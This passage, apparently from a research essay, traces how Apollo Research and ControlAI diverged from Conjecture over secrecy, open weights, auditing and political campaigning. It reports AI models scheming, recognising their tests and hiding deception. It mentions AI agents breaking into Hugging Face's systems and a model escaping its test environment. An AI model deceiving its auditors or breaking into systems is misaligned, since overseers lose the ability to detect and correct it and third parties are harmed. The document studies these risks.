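ControlAI also uses opinion polls to argue that the public is on its side. Longterm Wiki mentions polling published by ControlAI that showed opposition to superintelligence, but doesn't give the questions, sample or percentages. The wording would matter a great deal because ControlAI's definitions of superintelligence vary, and people might support a ban under one but not another. Few respondents will have thought about the subject beforehand, so even a well-designed poll would be weak evidence of how they might vote.

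The group's support for video creators raises a similar question about what the public really thinks. In April 2026 the Washington Post examined creators who had received payment or other support, and Miotti has written about the program in a post called *ControlAI's Creator Outreach*. Helping someone make a video is ordinary campaigning as long as viewers know about the help. ControlAI has a particular reason to make sure viewers know, because a politician who learns that it supported several of the videos may also doubt the letters from constituents.

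### Has ControlAI been honest about its aims?

The most serious criticism comes from people who also worry that AI could wipe out humanity. A critic on LessWrong accused ControlAI's leaders of being "quite consistently deceptive" and of "strategic conflation" of that risk with other harms. A campaign that did this would win support from people who care about fake videos or lost jobs, then use it for policies meant to prevent extinction. Miotti complained that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had been making "vague accusations" against ControlAI for years, and asked for sources.

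Miotti defended ControlAI by saying it had talked about extinction earlier and more openly than almost anyone. He cited Leahy's speeches in 2023 and his own TIME article from that year, which argued that countries had to cooperate to prevent an existential catastrophe. He added that extinction is mentioned on ControlAI's home page, and that more than 130 lawmakers support campaigns that refer to it explicitly.

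ControlAI's early publications are evidence against the charge that it hides its views. The 2023 essay *Taking control* cited warnings of extinction from the heads of AI companies, and *A Narrow Path* was a plan for avoiding it. Lawmakers who worked with ControlAI understood this concern too, since extinction was the first thing Lord Fairfax asked the government to acknowledge.

Conflation is harder to rule out, because a group can be open about extinction in one place and recruit people with a different worry in another. In its first years, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes and for tougher rules in the EU's AI Act, and Miotti's list of public statements about extinction has nothing between October 2023 and October 2024. He offered the list only as a few examples, so the gap may mean nothing. Deepfakes are also a real problem, and someone worried about extinction could sincerely want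 to solve it. The evidence so far doesn't show that ControlAI misled its supporters about why it wanted those laws, which a critic would have to establish to prove deception.

The charge is more convincing when applied to how ControlAI and its allies describe their support in Parliament. The Torchbearer study describes the lawmakers' statement as "recognising AI extinction risk", and Miotti counts the signatures as proof that ControlAI doesn't blur the issue. But a lawmaker could sign that statement because they were worried about hacking or national security, without believing that AI might kill everyone or wanting a ban.

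## Which commitments did each group keep, and which did it drop?

Apollo Research kept Conjecture's hands-on work with AI models and a version of its secrecy rules. ControlAI kept little except the belief that superintelligence could soon destroy humanity. Neither group took up EleutherAI's practice of giving away large language models, which Conjecture had abandoned before either existed.

Sharing a commitment doesn't prove that one group got it from the other, because people who worry about AI tend to share many beliefs. METR is a useful comparison because, like Apollo, it tests frontier models for dangerous behavior, but it did not grow out of Conjecture. A commitment that Apollo shared with Conjecture but not with METR probably came from Conjecture.

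### The case for releasing models

Connor Leahy first changed his mind about openness before he co-founded EleutherAI. In 2019 he built his own version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, persuaded him not to release it, arguing that doing so would set a bad precedent. A year later he was helping to build an open copy of GPT-3.

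EleutherAI defended that project mainly by arguing that safety researchers need access to large models. Interpretability researchers have to examine the weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in larger models. EleutherAI thought the first transformative AI might be little more than a bigger language model, so it wanted researchers to start studying such models before they became truly dangerous. It was confident that models of GPT-3's size would not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and no hostile AI had taken over. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy said he wanted academics to have these models "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

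EleutherAI also argued that withholding its model would achieve almost nothing. It estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could get similar results by making an ordinary language model bigger. OpenAI estimated its own lead at six months at most, and organizations in the US, China and South Korea had already announced large models.

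On propaganda, EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop. It thought people would have to study machine-written text and develop defenses against it, as they had done with faked photographs instead of banning Photoshop.

The argument about access has held up well, since even researchers who left Conjecture, a closed company, have relied on open releases. For its 2026 paper, Goodfire's team trained a language model on EleutherAI's text collection, and Apollo used an open model from OpenAI in its study of reward-seeking.

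The argument that others will build the models anyway doesn't cover groups that can run a model but can't pay to train one. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of users to do more than 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them. That is plausible for a hostile government, but a small criminal gang may only be able to run a model if someone else trains it, so releasing the weights helps the gang much more. EleutherAI replied that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, just about anyone could. But few criminals could expect a cloud company to lend them the chips.

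EleutherAI committed to releasing its models, except that it would have withheld one with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. It has kept that commitment and still aims to ensure that the study of large models "is not restricted to a handful of companies".

### Conjecture's secrecy rules

Leahy dropped open release as the default when he started Conjecture. In April 2022 he said that EleutherAI had found it hard to contain risky ideas in an open community, and that Conjecture would not release its models unless it had a particular reason to. Clearer Thinking later introduced him as having moved from an open-source approach to a "closed-source" one.

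That year Conjecture also published its infohazard policy, the rules on withholding research that might do harm. The policy dealt with only one kind of harm: helping others build AGI sooner. Conjecture was sure some of its staff would come across such information, since people who study how to align a model may also discover how to make it more capable.

The rules covered more than code and new inventions. They also barred employees from revealing to outsiders that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a published method for training networks faster, because this might draw attention to the method.

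Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list could know about the project.
- **Private:** particular groups could know, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organization.
- **Public:** anyone could know.

It used some simple arithmetic to justify keeping the lists short. If each person has a probability *p* of keeping a secret, and *n* people know it, then:

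chance that nobody leaks = *p*ⁿ

With *p* at 95%, the chance is about 77% for five people but only 21% for 30. The formula assumes that people lapse independently, which is probably too simple, but the chance still falls as the group grows.

Making a project secret was much easier than publishing it. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had to accept any request for secrecy unless he could show that the case was complicated. Moving a secret project to the private level required him and every member to agree. Publishing a private project required agreement from every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering well-known alignment researchers as the outsiders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

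Conjecture published its secrecy policy partly to hold itself accountable, but outsiders couldn't check whether it was following the rules without knowing what it was hiding. Under the policy, they ideally wouldn't even know how many secret projects there were. Employees were supposed to admit to keeping secrets if asked directly, but Conjecture also advised them that it was usually safer not to hint that there were any.

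One reader asked for a progress report on the policy in six months, but noted that Conjecture might not be able to give one without leaking something. In November 2022, Conjecture announced that most of its work had made no meaningful progress, and readers could not tell whether its secret projects had gone any better.

The policy also had drawbacks inside the company. Another reader warned that Leahy would be the only person who knew every secret, so he would have nobody to discuss the whole strategy with. Conjecture worried about its employees' isolation, since many were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues and talked mostly about work. The benefits are harder to assess, because keeping a discovery secret has no visible effect on the speed of AI development.

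People in other groups also worried about such leaks. Christiano, who founded the organization that METR came from, commented on a draft of the policy. So did Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now sits on Apollo's board. Their comments don't show that they agreed with every rule.

### Apollo starts in secret and then publishes

Apollo's early security policy has the same three levels as Conjecture's, with the same names. Apollo wrote that it drew them from an existing scheme and from "our own experiences with infohazard policies". That existing scheme was almost certainly Conjecture's. Dan Braun, a former Conjecture researcher, drafted Apollo's policy with Marius Hobbhahn, and Lee Sharkey, another former Conjecture researcher, suggested changes.

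| | Conjecture, 2022 | Apollo, soon after its launch |
|---|---|---|
| New projects start as secret | If they might help others build more capable AI | Always |
| Who sets the level | The project's leader and Leahy, who must normally accept a request for secrecy | Hobbhahn, after consulting whoever proposed the project |
| Who can see private work | Particular groups, inside or outside the company | All employees and selected outsiders |
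| Role of outside advisers | A strong majority must approve publication | Apollo might appoint some later |

Apollo's default was stricter than Conjecture's but easier to change. Hobbhahn could decide to publish without asking an outside panel, and Apollo promised an "active effort" to publish everything it considered safe.

Apollo has published a good deal, including results that reflected badly on its own tests. Longterm Wiki lists public code from Apollo for training sparse autoencoders, detecting deception and decomposing a network's parameters. The list also includes the insider-trading scenario that Apollo demonstrated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Other researchers can therefore examine how Apollo set up one of its best-known tests, which they could not do for Conjecture's secret projects.

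Apollo's reasons for secrecy were also partly different. Like Conjecture, it worried that research into how models work might speed up AI development, but it expected to handle AI companies' models as well. It considered hiding the owner's name even from its own staff, who would see only "model 1". This would protect a client's property but do little to slow AI development, since the client already has the information.

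Evaluations carry another risk, because a public test for dangerous behavior might help someone build a model that behaves that way. To reduce this risk, Apollo Research said in its launch announcement that it planned to test the components of a dangerous ability separately where it could. It compared this to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but doesn't know how to build one. Its security policy also ruled out training a very capable model to attempt a takeover just to see how far it would get.

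In November 2025 Apollo Research confirmed that new projects still start at the highest level of secrecy, and that anyone who wants to share one more widely must justify it. It also committed to describing its findings accurately to governments, companies and the public, and to basing its policy proposals on evidence. Apollo applied the same standard when it corrected its first account of GPT-5's test awareness.

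Apollo has kept Conjecture's commitment to withhold risky results. It probably inherited the system of levels from Conjecture, although its caution may come as much from the wider field. It has also restored some of EleutherAI's openness, though it publishes papers and code rather than large models.

### ControlAI and open weights

ControlAI has moved furthest from EleutherAI. In a 2024 interview, the Future of Life Institute's host asked Andrea Miotti whether stopping the spread of dangerous AI would mean limiting open-source models. Miotti preferred the term "open weights", because companies such as Meta publish a model's weights but not everything needed to recreate it. He then argued that sufficiently powerful systems must not spread ungoverned around the world, since its 8 billion people include terrorists and others who want to cause harm.

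Miotti and EleutherAI both started from the idea that a small number of dangerous people can do enormous damage. EleutherAI concluded that trying to keep models away from such people was futile, while Miotti wanted governments to do it. They disagreed about whether control is possible, which depends partly on the size of the model. Volunteers built a model with 20 billion parameters, but the largest training runs need data centers that inspectors can find. EleutherAI would also have withheld a sufficiently large model, so the two positions partly overlap.

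Miotti was answering a question in conversation and gave no threshold for "sufficiently powerful". His remarks show his general view, but not what ControlAI would do about a particular model.

His 2023 treaty proposal was more definite. It would have regulated any training run of more than 10^21 operations, and a calculation shows what this would have meant for EleutherAI. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, would have reached the limit after:

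10^21 ÷ (6 × 20 billion) ≈ 8 billion tokens

The treaty would have regulated the largest model that EleutherAI, Leahy's old collective, gave away. EleutherAI's training text contains hundreds of billions of tokens, so the model passed the treaty's limit early in its training. But the model falls far below the licensing threshold in ControlAI's later policy brief.

Leahy came to see open-source AI as a possible source of danger. In a November 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said he wouldn't be surprised if an open-source project built the first AGI, although he thought a large company was more likely to. He also said some open-source work had surprised him, but he refused to say which when the host asked. The host inferred that he didn't want to draw attention to it, which was the reason Conjecture had given for keeping quiet about known techniques.

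It isn't clear whether ControlAI has its own policy on withholding research. It has little need for one, because it doesn't develop models and its campaign depends on spreading its arguments as widely as possible.

### How soon, and how dangerous?

Leahy and Miotti gave similar warnings in late 2024. Miotti expected superintelligence within 3 to 15 years, while Leahy put the deadline "in the next couple of years". Miotti believed that humanity would die if everyone rushed ahead, and Leahy said that an uncontrolled superintelligence would mean "game over". Neither gave a probability of extinction, and these statements aren't estimates of the overall risk because they assume that someone builds superintelligence without solving the problem of control.

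*The Compendium*, written by Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and two others, presented the reasoning behind these warnings as a "comprehensive worldview". ControlAI has kept to that worldview, and in 2026 it was still warning that superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

Hobbhahn's position is harder to establish. In its May 2023 launch announcement, Apollo described deception by AI as a crucial part of many catastrophic scenarios. It thought the models of the time were too weak to cause such catastrophes and expected this to change, but gave neither a date nor a probability. Its later work shows that it still considers the danger serious. This doesn't establish whether Hobbhahn's own estimates are close to Leahy's and Miotti's, since someone who put the risk at 5% could have good reason to do the same research.

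In a 2023 survey of Conjecture's staff, the median risk estimate was 70%, and most dates given for AGI were 2030 or 2035. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the wider field answered a similar survey. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

The surveys used different questions and were nearly three years apart, but together they suggest that Conjecture had ordinary timelines and was unusually pessimistic. The heads of AI companies have also warned of extinction, so ControlAI's fear of it is weak evidence that the group inherited anything from Conjecture. ControlAI's near-certainty about what will happen without a ban is more distinctive, and Miotti developed that view alongside Conjecture's leaders.

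ControlAI has sometimes stated its claims more strongly than its evidence allowed. *A Narrow Path* said that AI companies publicly describe superintelligence as a matter of "when" rather than "if". A reader who checked the sources found more cautious phrases, such as "could arrive". Another noticed that the evidence for AI's ability to rival humanity was a 2023 article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. That reader thought the claim was probably true, but that the article didn't support it. Apollo's rules on communicating research would require more care.

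### Work on real models

Apollo approached research as practically as Conjecture's founders had. In 2023 it wrote that a shortage of engineers and hands-on researchers was holding it back more than any conceptual question. It was still doing this kind of research on 3 December 2026, when its *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* featured new work on why some traits become more common in models during reinforcement learning.

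Apollo didn't necessarily learn this from Conjecture. METR was already testing whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources when Apollo started, and any group that evaluates models has to work with them.

Apollo listed its plan for fundamental interpretability research as one of the main differences between itself and METR, which then relied mostly on behavioral tests. Other groups, such as Anthropic, also did interpretability research, but Apollo's work on superposition had begun at Conjecture. So for about two years Apollo kept a commitment that Conjecture had given up, then dropped it too.

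ControlAI has no comparable research. Its website lists only campaigning work, and by 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany.

Miotti sees a use for technical safety research but expects AI developers to do it. In the 2024 interview, he suggested that a company might use interpretability to prove that a general AI system would not help anyone build weapons, or might show that it had not trained the system on any chemical data.

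### Paying for the work

By late 2022 Conjecture had decided it should have looked for investors sooner. Apollo started with donations, but its launch announcement said it might become a public benefit corporation and might sell audits or interpretability tools.

Apollo took on investors in 2026, as Conjecture had in 2022. This looks more like a coincidence than something Apollo inherited from Conjecture, because Anthropic had combined commercial funding with a public-benefit purpose before Apollo existed. ControlAI dropped the commercial approach and operates through non-profits.

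### The six commitments compared

| Commitment | Apollo Research | ControlAI | Inherited or shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of models | Changed: publishes papers and code | Dropped: Miotti opposed open weights for sufficiently powerful AI in 2024 | Publishing papers and code is common in research |
| Hands-on work with models | Kept: new research in December 2026 | Dropped: lists no technical research in 2026 | Common; METR did it too |
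| Interpretability as a route to safety | Kept from 2023 to 2025, then dropped | Dropped: leaves it to developers | Apollo inherited researchers and a project from Conjecture |
| Short timelines and high extinction risk | Unclear: no date or probability in its 2023 announcement | Kept: 3 to 15 years in 2024; possibly before 2030 in 2026 | Timelines common; ControlAI's certainty probably came partly from Conjecture |
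| Withholding risky results | Kept: secret by default in 2023 and 2025 | Unclear: has little such research to withhold | Apollo's levels probably inherited; the caution was common |
| Commercial funding | Changed: donations first, investors from 2026 | Dropped: non-profit | Probably coincidence |

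## Why did one group turn to auditing and the other to politics?

The two groups probably had different reasons. Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after the company dropped their research and joined Marius Hobbhahn, who wanted to audit AI companies. Conjecture's leaders came to see those companies as the main danger and began campaigning against them. This is an inference from dates and from what each group wrote at the time, because few of those who left have publicly explained why.

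There are five possible explanations, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What should be true of Apollo | What should be true of ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Different skills | Researchers went on doing research they knew | People with policy experience went into politics |
| Conjecture's turn away from interpretability | Its researchers left soon afterwards and continued the old project | No particular effect |
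| Opposed views on AI companies | Apollo chose to work with the companies | ControlAI chose to oppose them |
| Different funders | Donors for auditing came before the plan to audit | Donors for campaigning came before the campaign |
| The openings of 2023 | Apollo started once companies wanted evaluators | ControlAI started once the UK's AI summit was coming |

### Different skills

Skills explain some of the individual choices. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge were researchers and stayed in research, while Andrea Miotti had worked on technology policy in Brussels before he joined Conjecture.

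Skills don't explain why one group chose politics and the other auditing. Connor Leahy had built language models and Gabriel Alfour had run a software company, yet both ended up warning politicians about extinction. Apollo's researchers from Conjecture knew how to examine a network's internals, but they had published nothing resembling Apollo's tests for deception. The testing half of Apollo's plan probably came from Hobbhahn or one of the others from outside Conjecture.

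### Conjecture drops interpretability

The dates fit this explanation well. In November 2022, Conjecture still intended to include mechanistic interpretability in its next research plan, and reported that its interpretability team had learned more in the past two months than in the previous six. The team published its work on sparse autoencoders in December and was still improving it in February 2023. Conjecture announced Cognitive Emulation at the end of that month, and Apollo launched three months later with at least three of the team's members.

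A lack of money seems to have contributed to the change. Conjecture wrote that it would have preferred to back many research projects at once, but had too little funding and would concentrate on a single plan.

Sharkey's and Braun's later careers support the same explanation. They continued their work on superposition at Apollo, then left for Goodfire when Apollo decided to concentrate on evaluations. Both had now left two employers that had turned away from interpretability. They probably joined Apollo more to continue their research than to become auditors.

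The anonymous critique of Conjecture from June 2023 adds a little evidence. It said many interpretability researchers had left after the change of plan, but it quoted none of them and didn't say the change was their reason. It also gave other reasons someone might have wanted to leave. The critics thought most of Conjecture's published research was poor, that the company had hired too fast, and that Leahy exaggerated and told investors and safety donors different things.

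Conjecture's management called the critique a hit piece and refused to answer it point by point. They agreed that the research had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so. They thought the critics were turning a disagreement about strategy into an attack on Conjecture's reputation. The company had criticized safety donors for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4.

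Hobbhahn joined the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had never worked at Conjecture, but he had talked to people who had. He defended the company's habit of trying many ideas quickly and publishing rough results, and said its work on sparse autoencoders had led several independent researchers to change direction. He wrote that he had "no stake in defending Conjecture", which slightly understated his connection, since the people who did the sparse autoencoder work had just helped him start Apollo.

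Hobbhahn also had two main criticisms of Conjecture: its leadership style and its choice of Cognitive Emulation, which he didn't think was the most effective thing it could do. He gave these as his own views, though the people who left may well have shared them. The current and former employees he asked were fairly positive about the company. They expected someone who wanted a career in alignment to learn more there than on an ordinary team at Google.

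Hobbhahn initially objected strongly to the critics' advice not to work at Conjecture. Another commenter persuaded him that advising against an employer shouldn't require more evidence than recommending one. He came to think the advice was appropriate but badly worded.

None of this explains why ControlAI turned to politics. Miotti stayed at Conjecture when the interpretability researchers left, and he was still there that October, when he was already running ControlAI's campaign.

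### The dispute over AI companies

That campaign was against responsible scaling policies, which AI companies set for themselves. Under such a policy, a company tests each new model for dangerous abilities and promises to hold back further development if it finds one and doesn't yet have suitable protections. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded and whose evaluation team became METR, promoted the idea. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023.

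The next month Leahy and Alfour attacked the policies and their supporters in an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had talked to investors, politicians and AI safety researchers about a pause, and said that too many of them thought stopping progress towards AGI would be best but wasn't going to happen. According to the essay, these people thought it better to support something achievable and keep quiet about wanting more, because people who sound extreme lose influence.

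Leahy and Alfour called this lying, since it "predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the speaker intends. They also thought it was bad strategy. Whenever they asked for a halt, they were up against the impression that most safety researchers disagreed and knew an acceptable way to continue. Each person who kept quiet made a halt look more extreme, which gave the next person another reason to keep quiet. "If you feel stuck in the Overton window," they wrote, "it is because YOU ARE the Overton window." (The Overton window is the range of opinions that the public finds respectable.)

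The essay proposed that ARC and Open Philanthropy jointly declare that all progress towards AGI should stop, and that otherwise there was a more than 10% chance everyone would die. Safety staff at AI companies could repeat this, and then the companies' leaders could too, until enough people had joined to organize against anyone who kept racing. The essay complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used responsible scaling to make a moratorium look like the most extreme position. It also accused Christiano of the "loudest silence".

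This was a big change of tone. Eleven months earlier, Conjecture had praised other alignment researchers for "acting in good faith" and had hoped that debates and workshops would change their plans. It had also published its secrecy rules to encourage others to adopt similar ones. Many groups expressed support, but none publicly did the same. The open letter that Leahy signed in March 2023 didn't produce a pause either. In its June reply to the anonymous critics, Conjecture's management recommended a ban on superintelligence and strong opposition to the companies trying to build it. The failure of voluntary cooperation probably helped persuade Conjecture's leaders to seek legislation, although they haven't described it that way.

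ControlAI took the argument to the public. According to an ARC employee who commented on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on LessWrong, ControlAI hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London. A video on the truck showed Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and OpenAI's Sam Altman warning of "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". The employee had first come across ControlAI through a tweet that showed Amodei in distorted colors, much like a political attack ad.

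On 18 October, ControlAI's website did not yet identify who was behind it. It later listed Miotti as director, "also working at Conjecture". Some readers wanted Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection, since they were attacking the same people in their essay. Others defended anonymous political speech, or thought the video was fair because it quoted people accurately.

Many supporters of responsible scaling rejected the charge of lying. One commenter, almost certainly Christiano, pointed out that he often said slower development would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He usually added that it would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected governments to want clearer evidence first. Another reader compared this to campaigning for a $15 minimum wage while wanting $20, which is honest as long as the campaigner doesn't hide that preference.

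Others defended the policies themselves. One commenter thought that well-designed policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%, partly because they would stop development if tests showed the need. Some expected a pause to do harm. It could push research underground or into countries with looser rules, and a failed attempt at a complete shutdown might make extinction more likely. Another commenter compared the demand for a pause to climate politics, where scientists helped by confirming the danger but could damage their cause by endorsing an end to economic growth.

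The charge of lying is weak against Christiano, because ControlAI's own truck showed that he had spoken publicly about the danger, and he had an honest reason for not calling for a halt. The charge may be fairer against others. One reader who had interviewed people working in AI policy said that many of them promoted regulation by talking about biological weapons. The reader guessed, while admitting to having no specific evidence, that some would understate their fear of an AI takeover if a politician asked directly.

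The essay's aggressive tone also lost it support. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a discussion on the same forum, one participant agreed that people who hide their beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but disliked the talk of lying and cowardice. She used to have a similar rant, but had become more sympathetic to people who work with governments after moving to Washington. In *On Lies and Liars*, one of the essay's authors was disappointed that some readers had responded by arguing that lies of omission aren't lies.

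ControlAI's case against responsible scaling policies has become stronger since 2023. These policies can work only if tests detect danger in time. Apollo has since found that its early-warning tests predicted scheming poorly, and that the newest models often recognize its tests. Even a regulator that could stop companies from ignoring bad results couldn't make the tests reliable.

### What Apollo hoped to achieve

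Apollo had taken the opposite approach to AI companies from the start. In its May 2023 launch announcement, it said it would work with them and help them find out whether their models were deceptive, to prevent the release of deceptive models.

Apollo's theory of change was that good auditing could turn a "one-shot" alignment problem into a many-shot one. A powerful AI could hide its aims until nobody can stop it, leaving its developers only one attempt at alignment. Auditors who exposed the deception early enough would let the developers change their methods and try again.

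A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of producing an aligned AI, and auditors have a probability *d* of catching a misaligned one. Developers start again whenever the auditors catch one, so:

chance of ending with an aligned AI = *p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If *p* were 30%, to use an illustrative figure, the developers would have a 30% chance of success without auditors. Auditors who catch half of all misaligned models would raise that chance to 46%. Catching 90% would raise it to 81%, and catching 99% would raise it to 98%.

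These figures assume that auditors are equally good at catching each new attempt. But developers might train a model until the tests stop finding deception, which could teach it to hide deception better and lower *d*. Auditing also depends on developers stopping when an auditor tells them to. Apollo said that auditing alone wouldn't produce safe AGI, and that somebody still had to solve alignment.

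The model also helps explain why people with similar fears can disagree about auditing. In it, the chance of disaster is 70% without auditors and 19% with auditors who catch 90% of misaligned AI systems. Someone who thinks a ban is impossible will see that reduction as a reason to help the companies, while someone who thinks a ban could work will see the remaining 19% as a reason to stop them.

The two groups broadly agree that AI developers should have to prove their models are safe, as drug companies and aircraft makers do for their products. Apollo hoped its demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade companies and lawmakers of this, while Miotti wanted the law to require such proof.

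Views on AI companies therefore explain the two groups' behavior well, but they explain less well why the researchers left Conjecture. None of the researchers is known to have cited such views as a reason for leaving, and Leahy and Alfour's essay came out months after Apollo's launch and didn't mention it.

### Money

Apollo announced its plan to audit AI companies in May 2023, a month before its first large grant on record, which came from Open Philanthropy. This timing doesn't suggest that donors chose Apollo's direction. But Apollo already had some money from donors it didn't name, who may have influenced the plan. Its founders may also have guessed what safety donors would support.

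Conjecture's relationship with those donors was much worse. It spent months making its research easier for them to understand, then regretted the effort because it slowed the research. The anonymous critics reported that Conjecture later tried to raise money from investors close to the safety community and largely failed, and they advised donors not to fund it. That October, Leahy and Alfour publicly criticized Open Philanthropy, which had just funded Apollo. ControlAI could hardly have started such a campaign if it had relied on the same donor, but its early funders are not known, so it is impossible to say whether they shaped its choice.

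### The openings of 2023

Both kinds of work became easier to start in 2023. OpenAI had let ARC test GPT-4 before releasing it in March, which showed that companies might let outsiders evaluate their models. In June, the British government announced an international summit on AI safety for that autumn.

The summit can't have inspired Apollo, which had already launched, but it is a more plausible influence on ControlAI. The truck was circling Parliament a few weeks before the summit, and Miotti wrote his treaty proposal for the governments that would attend. But Conjecture's leaders had favored a ban since at least June, and Leahy was talking to British policymakers by then, so the summit probably affected the campaign's timing more than its aim.

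Apollo also used the summit, to demonstrate its insider-trading test. An opportunity that both groups took can't explain why they went in different directions.

The demand for evaluators is a more helpful explanation. Apollo wanted to set up pilot projects with AI companies as soon as possible, although the market for evaluations hardly existed. Responsible scaling policies made this less risky, because a company that ties its decisions to tests needs people who can run them. ControlAI was campaigning against these policies in the autumn of 2023.

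### Apollo goes to Washington

Apollo has never stayed entirely out of politics. Its launch announcement offered to help write rules for audits, suggest legislation and show lawmakers what models could do.

By May 2026, Apollo Research had a governance team working on loss of control over AI, companies' use of unreleased models, and AI that does AI research. A member of the team led the chapter on loss of control in that year's *International AI Safety Report*. The team had also interpreted the EU's AI Act for a legal commentary and written an article for TIME with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Apollo planned to open an office in Washington in June because the US government had become much more interested in its work.

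Hobbhahn testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, at a hearing on "rogue AI". Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the discussion focused mostly on a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to appear, and argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead.

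In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than alignment research. For example, when asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also said that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting less reliable, and recommended four steps to take before models learn to hide their deception.

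Other evaluators do this too. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the same hearing and told the senators that they needed reliable information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Evaluators can supply that information without asking for a ban, and politicians may trust them more because they don't campaign for one.

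ControlAI hasn't moved towards auditing in the same way. Miotti has agreed with a writer who argued that "only a strong public movement driving government regulation" could solve the problem. He claims that ControlAI was among the first to push others in AI safety to speak more openly about extinction, the stated aim of Leahy and Alfour's essay.

There is little sign that ControlAI relies on Apollo's findings, even though they support its claim that nobody can verify the goals of advanced models. When Miotti wanted an example of a model escaping its test environment, he used one of OpenAI's tests. His list of ControlAI's main public statements about extinction consists of speeches, articles and testimony by him, Leahy and Alfour.

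Apollo could still move closer to ControlAI. In 2023 it promised that if its tests proved inadequate, it would say so publicly and argue against developing and releasing potentially dangerous models. Hobbhahn has now told the Senate that the tools are getting worse. If they keep getting worse, that promise would require Apollo to oppose particular models, though not to support a ban on superintelligence.
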